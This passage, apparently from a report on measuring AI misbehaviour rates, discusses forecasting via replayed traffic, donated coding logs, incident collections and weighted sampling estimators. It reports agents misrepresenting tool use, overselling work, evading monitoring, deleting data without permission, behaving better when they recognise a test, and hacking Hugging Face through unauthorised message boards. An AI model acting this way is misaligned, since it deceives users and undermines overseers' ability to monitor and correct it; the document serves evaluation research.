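| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools predicted that the behaviour would triple and was off by only 4%. The other two forecasts were worse than assuming no change. Excluding fabricated facts from the average would put the simulation ahead of the baseline, while excluding lying about tools would put it much further behind. Because the result depends so much on single categories, the test doesn't establish which method is generally better.

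The simulation did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline on eight. OpenAI argues that these behaviours matter most for deciding on a release. That is reasonable, but a company doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change this much. If the simulation predicts a large change, the company still has to work out whether the model has changed or the forecast is wrong.

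Over three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the behaviours differ so much in frequency that even a crude forecast will rank them well. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changed.

The median error, which OpenAI gives as a factor of 1.5, is a more useful summary. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the actual rate might be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times the median error. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from 17%, but often not to tell whether a new model is 20% safer.

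### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off arithmetic as a web search. The forecast suggested that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but the behaviour tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. This replay uses the right user requests, so any difference between its rate and the real rate must come from the replay environment or from chance. Comparing it with the original forecast shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without the environment's errors, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

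So for this release, a random sample of earlier users represented later users fairly well. Using it introduced an error of at most a factor of 2.5 in any category, whereas choosing prompts for their difficulty inflated the raw rates by factors of 61 to 1,200. The researchers suspect that most of the environment error came from generating replies through different software from the product's, a problem they have since fixed. They also think more recent conversations would have reduced the error from changes in use.

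All the releases were similar chatbots, so the 2.5 figure might not hold after a bigger change. A new tool or a much more capable model could lead people to ask for different things. The study also excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and some other traffic from both the forecasts and the later measurements, so their agreement is no evidence that the method works for that traffic.

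OpenAI tested the replay environment again for the GPT-5.6 system card by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for deception and similar behaviour were too large to be chance.

OpenAI had changed its methods so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly check that card's forecasts, including the 0.056% for harassment. The GPT-5.6 card reports a harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of 8.6 per 100,000 turns, or 0.0086%, which is 85% lower. Most of that difference must come from the change in method. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, the only significant changes in disallowed content were a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad mental health responses.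 An 85% fall in harassment would almost certainly have been significant too.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because each tool call can depend on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

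They measured realism by showing an AI judge a real run and a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A judge that could not tell the two apart would pick the simulated run 50% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds to fool this kind of judge, so the result may somewhat overstate its realism. In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated run about 42% of the time.

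There is some evidence that these simulations predict real behaviour. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the model would take severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports increases of similar size when its staff began using the model. It regards this as evidence about use by its staff, not by customers.

### When models recognise a test

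The calculations above assume that a model responds to a prompt the same way wherever it appears. This assumption is wrong if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. Suppose a model would fail 20% of the prompts in a hand-written test if it didn't recognise them, but it recognises 90% of them and behaves well on those. Its measured failure rate will be 2%, however many such prompts the tester writes. Choosing hard prompts raises the measured failure rate above the rate in ordinary use, while recognition can lower it, and the tester can't tell from the score how large each effect is.

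Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They asked separate copies of the model whether a transcript came from real use or a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
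|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked, but not that it notices tests unprompted or acts on that knowledge. The model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

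The other rows are more relevant, but their results vary a lot between tests. In the group with the 26.8% figure, one test about sabotaging safety research supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model mentioned being tested in 44% of those 6,000. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the group's 15 tests. Monitors also rated, from 0 to 100, how much thoughts about oversight had affected the model's decisions. The average was 0.08 for real traffic and between 50 and 73 for the two groups of alignment tests. These ratings depend on how the monitors read the model's reasoning, so they don't prove that the thoughts changed what the model did.

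The model recognizing that it is being tested probably explains little of the gap between GPT-5.5's two harassment rates. The Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests built from production traffic don't have this problem. The study's recognition figures are for other tests, many of which use artificial scenarios.

Replayed conversations may also have this problem. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, the reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that a mixture of models produced the original traffic, which makes the 0.76% a poor baseline. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

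That check can only remove cases where the model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra mentioned being tested in 51% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

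## Donated logs, public datasets and collections of incidents

Only a company can check a forecast against its own private traffic. Outside researchers must use transcripts that users chose to publish, that a company handed over, or that someone wrote up because something went wrong. The conclusions these transcripts can support depend on whose conversations could have entered the collection and whose did.

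### Coding sessions that developers published

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, counted two kinds of misbehaviour in about 8,600 coding-agent sessions for the AI research organisation Transluce. An agent oversells when it presents its work as more complete or better checked than it is. It evades monitoring when it weakens the review of its work without the user's permission. An AI judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents:

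| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

Chance can't explain the gap. The 0.0% figure means at most one case, since two would round to 0.1%. With one case, the 95% upper bound on the rate in Transluce's traffic would be about 0.13%, and the SWE-chat rate is more than ten times that.

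Transluce's staff may use different models, give their agents different jobs, or state more clearly what an agent must leave alone. Because they study AI misbehaviour, they may also supervise their agents more closely. We can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right, but they do show that a rate measured in one group of developers can be a poor guide to the rate in another. The sampling error on the 1.9% is about 0.4 points either way, while the difference between the two groups is nearly the full 1.9 points. A third company has little reason to expect either rate in its own log.

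The difference between the two rates matters for Zhang's argument that even a low rate means many incidents because agents now write so much code. A million sessions would include 19,000 cases of severe monitor evasion at the SWE-chat rate, but fewer than 1,300 at Transluce's. It is more certain that roughly 95 real sessions contained severe monitor evasion, provided the judge was right about them.

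A session enters the *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) only if the developer has installed Entire, a tool that logs coding agents, and opted into public logging. The code must also be in a public repository whose licence allows redistribution. These conditions exclude companies' private code and favour people who try new tools early.

By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, but about 16% came from Entire's own repository. A single project with that large a share can change the overall rate substantially. If agents severely evaded monitoring in 6% of its sessions and 1.1% of all others, the overall rate would be 1.9%. Zhang published in August, so probably used the earlier release, which held 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). One of Zhang's examples probably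 comes from Entire's repository, because the agent deletes a test named after an Entire checkpoint.

Some sessions never reach the dataset because Entire saves the log alongside the code that a developer commits. If the developer throws away everything the agent did, the log is lost too. Baumann and colleagues report an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, but calculate that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a score of zero. With the same share missing, the rate of severe overselling across all sessions could be anywhere from 1.4%, if none of the missing sessions contained it, to 21.4%, if all of them did. It isn't obvious which end is closer, because a developer who catches an agent overselling may discard its work, while one who is fooled will commit it.

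Between April and September the dataset more than tripled, and the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. The added data included hundreds of new repositories and several months of later use, and the share of sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Any of these changes could have affected the survival rate, so the September figure is not just a more precise version of the April estimate.

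### Why these logs do not rank the models

Zhang reports results for individual models but warns that comparisons between them are unreliable, because each model ran on a different, non-random part of the data. Developers decide which model gets which job. Suppose two models behave identically, with severe overselling in 3% of hard tasks and 0.5% of easy ones. If developers give the first model 80% hard tasks and the second 20%, the first will severely oversell in 2.5% of its sessions and the second in 1%. An auditor could correct for difficulty if the log recorded it, but other factors in the developers' choice could still bias the comparison.

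*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined SWE-chat with chat histories that other developers had exported to public repositories, totaling 20,574 sessions. It counted a failure only where the developer visibly objected. This keeps the researchers from imposing their own idea of what the developer wanted, but it misses cases where an agent oversells its work without drawing such an objection.

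They found that the failure rate declined over time while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the failures. That share can grow even if agents misreport their work less often. For example, if failures fell from 200 to 120 per 1,000 sessions and inaccurate self-reports fell from 40 to 30, their share would rise from 20% to 25%.

The decline could come from better agents or from developers checking less. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months, which might suggest less checking. But users in those sessions pushed back about as often as in other sessions, which is some evidence against that explanation.

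### WildChat and the value of a measured error

OpenAI has measured the error in failure rates estimated from WildChat, a donated collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It replayed the conversations with recent models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in its private traffic. WildChat may therefore be no worse a source than SWE-chat, even though it is years out of date.

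Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat were weaker than those from recent private conversations but still informative. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Sheahan and Carroll put the average error at a factor of roughly three, so if the WildChat estimate is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate might be about 3 or 30. They also ranked the models on each kind of failure, once using WildChat and once using private traffic. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings would average 0.

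Across all five models tested, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who finds 10 failures in 100,000 WildChat replies can therefore put the rate in real use between roughly 0.9 and 110 per 100,000. The usual formula for sampling error would give 4 to 16, which is much too narrow. The wider range is still informative, because failure rates in the study differed by a factor of up to 10,000. More WildChat conversations would hardly narrow the range, since most of the uncertainty comes from the difference between WildChat and current use.

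The hypothetical company's flagged pool overstated the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 74, and its auditors had no way of knowing. If they had compared flagged and true rates for several earlier models and found a stable ratio, they could have divided the new flagged rate by it. A biased source is likewise usable if somebody has checked it against the truth and the next case resembles the ones they checked. Here the check required private traffic, so outsiders rely on an error estimate that only OpenAI could produce.

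WildChat probably does this well because its selection rule was mostly unrelated to the failures. The donors couldn't have chosen conversations that make GPT-5.4 fail, because GPT-5.4 didn't exist yet. The covariance between selection and failure in the bias formula is therefore small, even though the donors were an unusual group.

The error estimate covers OpenAI's models and ordinary chat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user turns, and 3% consist of a single greeting. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. They also report an average error of 3.6 across misalignment categories. These can't both be ordinary averages of the same errors, because a 37-fold gap would put the overall average above 12. Even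 so, the factor of 11 should not be applied to coding agents.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for predictions of concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat has an advantage over logs like SWE-chat for comparing models, because every model can answer the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. Anthropic researchers had already scored 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, even though they used very different prompts. But nobody compared either ranking with the other companies' private traffic, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may partly be measuring general quality, such as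 how well a model follows instructions.

### Conversations that users chose to rate

A company with full access can end up relying on self-selected conversations too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant, Claude, might distort a user's beliefs, substitute its moral judgements for the user's, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They call this "disempowerment potential". Their main results come from two different samples:

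| Finding | Conversations it rests on |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations | 1.5 million random consumer conversations, 12–19 December 2025 |
| Signs in 0.048% that a user had adopted a distorted belief | The same random sample |
| Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 | Over 500,000 conversations that users had rated |
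| Users gave such conversations a thumbs up more often than average | The same rated conversations |

The first two findings are prevalence estimates for one week of Claude.ai. They are probably somewhat low, because an initial filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations and users don't always reveal what they came to believe. Sharma and colleagues also estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This estimate depends on other chatbots resembling Claude, but the researchers expect the rates to vary substantially between providers.

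The trend is less certain. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated to look back a year. The rate rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But as Sharma and colleagues point out, better models may make fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, which would make disempowering conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

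Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations are disempowering, and users rate 2% of both these and the others. The rated set contains 20 disempowering conversations and 1,980 others, a rate of 1%. If the model then improves and users rate only 1% of the others, the set contains 20 disempowering conversations and 990 others. The rate roughly doubles, to about 2%, even though disempowerment hasn't changed.

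The approval finding covers only users who rated their conversations. It leaves out users who felt uneasy and closed the window, as well as satisfied users who never rate. Still, many users who rated these conversations liked them, which is a good reason for a company to be careful about training on ratings.

The results also suggest that rated conversations may be unusual. In the 1.5 million random conversations, the researchers detected no user who appeared to have made a moral judgement at odds with their own values. In the rated sample, which was a third the size, they found enough such cases to calculate an approval rate. The two samples cover different periods, so selection may not be the only cause of the difference.

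### Collections of incidents

In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the research organisation METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without human knowledge or permission. Part of its evidence is a collection of 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where they came from:

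| Source | Incidents | How they got in |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases after a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic published them, and METR's AI agent found them |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI published them, and METR's AI agent found them |
| Companies in the assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

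The 44 incidents can't be converted into a rate because there is no total number of agent runs to divide them by. They would be 0.44% of 10,000 runs, but only 0.000044% of 100 million. The count is also incomplete. METR found more than 100 successful cheats in its own tests but included only 18 incidents from them, and it included public incidents only if the source described them in enough detail.

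Comparisons within the collection have the same problem. Anthropic's system cards supplied seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's blog post, which may only mean that Anthropic published more. METR notes that 25 of the 44 incidents (57%) involved both deception and overreach, meaning the agent knowingly exceeded what it was supposed to do. If deceptive cases are more interesting to reviewers, that percentage will be higher than the share among all incidents.

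An agent that successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in a collection of documented incidents. This weakens METR's most reassuring observation, which is that no agent in its collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. METR acknowledges that there may be worse incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

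METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions. The 44 incidents show that agents do such things, but not how often, so they can't support "routinely". METR's separate count of how many apparently successful runs on long tasks involved cheating is better evidence because it has a denominator, but it applies to METR's tasks and leaves out runs in which the agent cheated and still failed.

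### Transcripts from a single incident

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk and colleagues investigated for METR with far more data than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI chose the period they examined. It ran from 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the system that the agents used to communicate, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

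OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the datasets, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

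The investigators then checked how complete the collection was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This method uses a small probability sample to test a large selected one, and it works because the investigators had a separate copy of the messages to draw from. The check is less informative about agents that only read the board, since they had no messages to sample.

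The choice of transcripts largely determines findings such as the share of agents that joined the attack. In the first set the share was presumably close to 100%, because OpenAI had searched for signs of the attack. Among the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 joined, or 58%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if hardly any joined without using the board, the share among all of them was at most about 3.5%. That figure covers only one set of hacking tasks, many of them impossible to solve as intended, so it is not an estimate of the rate among agents doing ordinary work.

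## Sampling designs that recover the true rate

An auditor who can sample from the complete log can use a detector to help select transcripts without biasing the estimated rate. The detector can make some transcripts far more likely to be drawn than others, as long as every transcript in the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the auditor weights each drawn transcript by one divided by that chance. For example, a transcript with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 transcripts.

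### Weighting by inverse probability

Let yᵢ be 1 if transcript i is bad and 0 if it is good, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the transcripts in the sample

To see why it is right on average, let Zᵢ be 1 if transcript i lands in the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The same estimate is then a sum over the whole log:

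(1/N) × Σ Zᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

Only Zᵢ depends on chance, and its average is πᵢ. The average of the estimate is therefore (1/N) × Σ πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ. The πᵢ cancel, leaving (1/N) × Σ yᵢ, which is the true rate.

Selection bias arose because bad transcripts had a higher π, and dividing by π removes that bias exactly. A poor detector makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate still centres on the true rate. If some transcripts have a π of zero, however, they drop out of the sum, and the estimate centres on a figure that leaves out their failures.

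*Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (De Waal and Scholtus, 2023) calls the idea surprisingly simple with hindsight. The idea mattered because statisticians no longer had to give everyone in a group the same chance of selection.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) applies the method to an AI tool that redacts names, race and similar details from documents for race-blind charging decisions. The researchers wanted a person to check about 100 of 4,879 documents, mostly short ones. They gave each short document a 3.84% chance of selection and each long one a 0.715% chance. The resulting sample had 78 short documents and 25 long ones. In the estimate, each sampled short document counts as 26 documents and each sampled long one as 140.

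The correction can be large. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports on a panel of AI judges that checked 3,000 of 46,479 machine translations from Pali, a sample that deliberately included many that looked risky. The panel found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, with a 95% interval of 6.0% to 7.9%. After the researchers weighted each risk group by its share of all the translations, the estimate fell to 2.9%, far below that interval.

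### Sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately

The hypothetical company can fix its audit with stratified sampling, which divides the log into groups, called strata, and draws transcripts at random from each one. Here the strata are the 10,790 flagged transcripts and the 989,210 unflagged ones. The auditors multiply the rate they find in each group by W, the group's share of the log, and add the two results.

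This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again, since every transcript in a group has the same inclusion probability. The draw within each group has to be random. If reviewers choose unflagged transcripts that look interesting, the inclusion probabilities are unknown. The textbook chapter *Stratified Sampling* calls this quota sampling.

The auditors then have to decide how many transcripts to read from each group. Let n be the number read from a group and σ the standard deviation of the outcome within it, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a group with rate p. The variance of the estimate is the sum of W²σ²/n over the two groups, so reading one more transcript from a group reduces the variance by about W²σ²/n². If this reduction is larger for one group, the auditors can lower the variance by moving some of their reading to that group. The variance is lowest when the reductions are equal, which happens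 when n is proportional to Wσ.

This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For the example it gives:

| | Share of the log (W) | Rate | σ | Wσ | Share of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.08% | 7.41% | 0.262 | 0.0028 | 17% |
| Unflagged | 98.92% | 0.02% | 0.0142 | 0.0141 | 83% |

Auditors mostly read transcripts that the detector did not flag, and nearly all of these are fine. They have to read them because the unflagged group is so large that a small error in its estimated rate has a big effect on the total. Each flagged transcript is still 18 times as likely to be drawn as an unflagged one.

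*Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation* (Zuev, 2013) shows that the variance under this rule is (ΣWσ)²/n, where n is now the total number of transcripts read. That comes to 0.000285/n, which is 3.5 times lower than the 0.000999/n for simple random sampling. Reading 10,000 transcripts this way gives about the same accuracy as reading 35,000 at random.

With a budget of 10,000, the auditors would read 1,674 flagged transcripts and 8,326 unflagged ones. Suppose they find 124 bad ones in the first group and two in the second, about what we would expect. Each flagged transcript they read represents 6.4 in the full set, and each unflagged one represents 119, so the estimate is about 799 + 238 = 1,037 bad transcripts in the million, or 0.104%. Without these weights, the same sample would give 126 out of 10,000, or 1.26%.

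The two unflagged failures contribute almost a quarter of the estimate. If the auditors had found only one, the estimate would have been 0.092%, and with none it would have been 0.080%. So the estimate is still uncertain, with a standard error of 0.017 percentage points against a true rate of 0.100%. Simple random sampling would have given a standard error of 0.032 percentage points.

### Dividing the reading without knowing the rates

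Zuev notes that Neyman allocation depends on the standard deviations, which the auditors don't know before they start, and that the best division for one outcome is usually not the best for another.

Using a small pilot to estimate the standard deviations can go badly wrong when failures are rare. A pilot of 300 unflagged transcripts has a 94% chance of containing no bad ones. The estimated σ for the unflagged group would then be zero, and Neyman allocation would assign all the remaining reading to the flagged pool, repeating the company's original mistake. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split. It also cites a report of severe failures when pilots contain too little data.

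Fortunately, the division doesn't have to be exact:

| Share of the reading that goes to unflagged transcripts | Standard error with 10,000 read (per 100,000) | Variance compared with simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 2.0 times higher |
| 50% | 20 | 2.4 times lower |
| 70% | 18 | 3.2 times lower |
| 83% (Neyman) | 17 | 3.5 times lower |
| 90% | 17 | 3.3 times lower |
| 98.9% (same as in the log) | 31 | 1.1 times lower |

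*Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of business surveys, proves that there is a flat region like this near the best compromise between Neyman allocation and sampling each group in proportion to its size. The auditors can therefore plan with a cautiously high guess. If they assumed that 0.1% of unflagged transcripts were bad, five times the real figure, they would devote 92% of their reading to that group and get a variance only 9% above the minimum. Guessing too low is riskier, because they would then read more flagged transcripts and fewer unflagged ones.

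Another option is to estimate the variation with a cheaper model. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups test inputs by how much a surrogate model's answers to them vary in meaning, and uses that variation to decide how many labels each group gets.

If some transcripts take longer to judge than others, the auditors should divide Wσ by the square root of the time per transcript. For example, if flagged transcripts took four times as long, the unflagged share of the sample would rise from 83% to 91%.

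The second drawback matters when one sample has to serve several purposes. For a behaviour unrelated to the flag, the 10,000 transcripts in the example would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 8,500 simple random transcripts, because the unequal weights add noise. This loss matters little if the company mainly cares about the behaviour its detector was built for.

The benefit also depends on how much the groups differ. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) examines dividing human reviews between a group where an AI judge predicts human ratings well and one where it predicts them poorly. Varying the sampling rate between the groups saved at most 12.9% of the reviews in the cases the paper compared. It saves 71% in the example, where the two groups' failure rates differ by a factor of 367.

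### What a clean unflagged sample adds

Suppose the company has already read its whole flagged pool and can afford only a few more transcripts. Before, it could say only that the true rate was between 0.08% and 99.0%. If it now reads some random unflagged transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the 3/n rule puts an upper limit on the rate in that group:

| Random unflagged transcripts read, all good | Upper limit on the rate among unflagged | Range for the true rate |
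|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.08% to 99.0% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.08% to 10.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.08% to 1.07% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.18% |

Reviewing thirty transcripts, perhaps an afternoon's work, narrows the range more than reviewing the previous 10,790 did. Reviewing about 380 would lower the upper limit to 0.87%. The company could have reached the same limit earlier by assuming that its detector favours bad transcripts by a factor of at least ten, but it could not check that assumption.

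These are 95% limits, so the true rate can fall outside them by chance. If a sample of 300 unflagged transcripts contains no failures, the result should be reported as a range, because the weighted estimate would be 0.08%, as if the detector had missed nothing. A single failure in that sample would raise the estimate to 0.41%. Neither figure is close to the true rate of 0.1%, although estimates from many such samples would average 0.1%.

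### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest, an image- and video-sharing site, has run every day for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to posts that break a given policy, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one.

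Each post that somebody viewed that day gets a weight:

weight = viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵞ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero when the score is close to zero. Posts without a score, such as very new ones, get a typical value like the day's median, so they can still be drawn. A post's chance on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

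Pinterest gets billions of views a day and prefers not to hold the whole population in memory. It gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U)/weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. Posts with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept. The system also saves the cut-off value τ, so that anyone can later calculate a post's approximate inclusion probability as 1 − exp(−weight × τ). An AI company could use the same method to sample conversations as they arrive, before it has to delete them.

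An AI model then judges the sampled posts, and the system estimates the rate as

(Σ violating views/p) / (Σ views/p)

where p is each post's chance on a single draw and both sums run over the sample. A risky post is more likely to be drawn but counts for less per view. The score therefore affects which posts the judge sees without deciding which ones count as violations. Pinterest checks some of the judge's labels against human reviewers, using posts from the same random draw.

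Dobi and colleagues report that weighting by risk put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample as weighting by views alone, depending on the policy. Their system labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each of three typical policies. In the best case, comparing weekly averages can detect relative changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate. That rate correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a company relying on reports would have seen a different trend.

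Pinterest keeps the actual rates secret, and nobody knows the true ones, so the evidence that the estimates are unbiased comes from theory and simulation. For the simulation, the researchers created 300,000 artificial posts, about 0.5% of them violating, and drew 10,000 at a time with different values of γ:

| γ | Effective sample size by Kish's formula | Width of the 95% interval compared with γ = 1 |
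|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 10,000 | 1.85 times as wide |
| 1 | 4,300 | 1 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.85 times as wide |
| 4 | about 100 | 2.9 times as wide |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the estimate much more precise. At γ = 4 the violating share reached 20%, but the interval was wider than with no risk weighting. The sample contained many violations that each represented very few views, while a few low-score posts represented a very large number of views and dominated the estimate. Finding many violations therefore doesn't mean the estimated rate is accurate. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

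Kish's formula estimates the effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of their squares. Risk weighting at γ = 1 made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, which would have needed about 34,000 posts to match it. Yet the formula gives an effective sample size of 4,300, as if risk weighting had wasted more than half the sample. This is because the formula depends only on how unequal the weights are, and not on whether the extra draws went where the violations were. It is still useful as a warning, since a figure of 100 out of 10,000 means that a few posts dominate the estimate.

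The researchers also made the risk score worse while leaving the posts unchanged, to imitate a detector going out of date. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe. In an audit of flagged transcripts alone, the same deterioration would have looked like a change in the model's behaviour. Kish's figure barely changed, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in each sample.

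AI transcripts usually have no view counts. An auditor would drop views from the formula to estimate a rate per conversation, or could replace them with the number of turns in each conversation to estimate a rate per turn.

The right exponent, γ, depends on what the score means. If the score is a calibrated probability of failure, Neyman's reasoning suggests a γ of about one half, because σ is roughly the square root of that probability when failures are rare. A transcript with 400 times the risk should then be 20 times as likely to be drawn. Pinterest's simulated scores were not probabilities, which may be why higher values of γ worked well with them.

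### Combining strata with risk weights

Strata and risk scores can also work together. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, developed a version at Amazon for checking how often a deployed classifier is wrong. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the cases into groups using recorded features, such as the predicted class or the model version.
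2. Give each group a share of the labels equal to its share of the cases.
3. Within each group, draw cases with higher risk scores more often, and weight each one by its chance under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance.

Dividing labels in proportion to group size avoids the need to guess the standard deviations, a step the researchers consider infeasible in most monitoring. In the million-transcript example, this division lost nearly all the benefit of stratifying, but here using the risk scores within each group can recover it.

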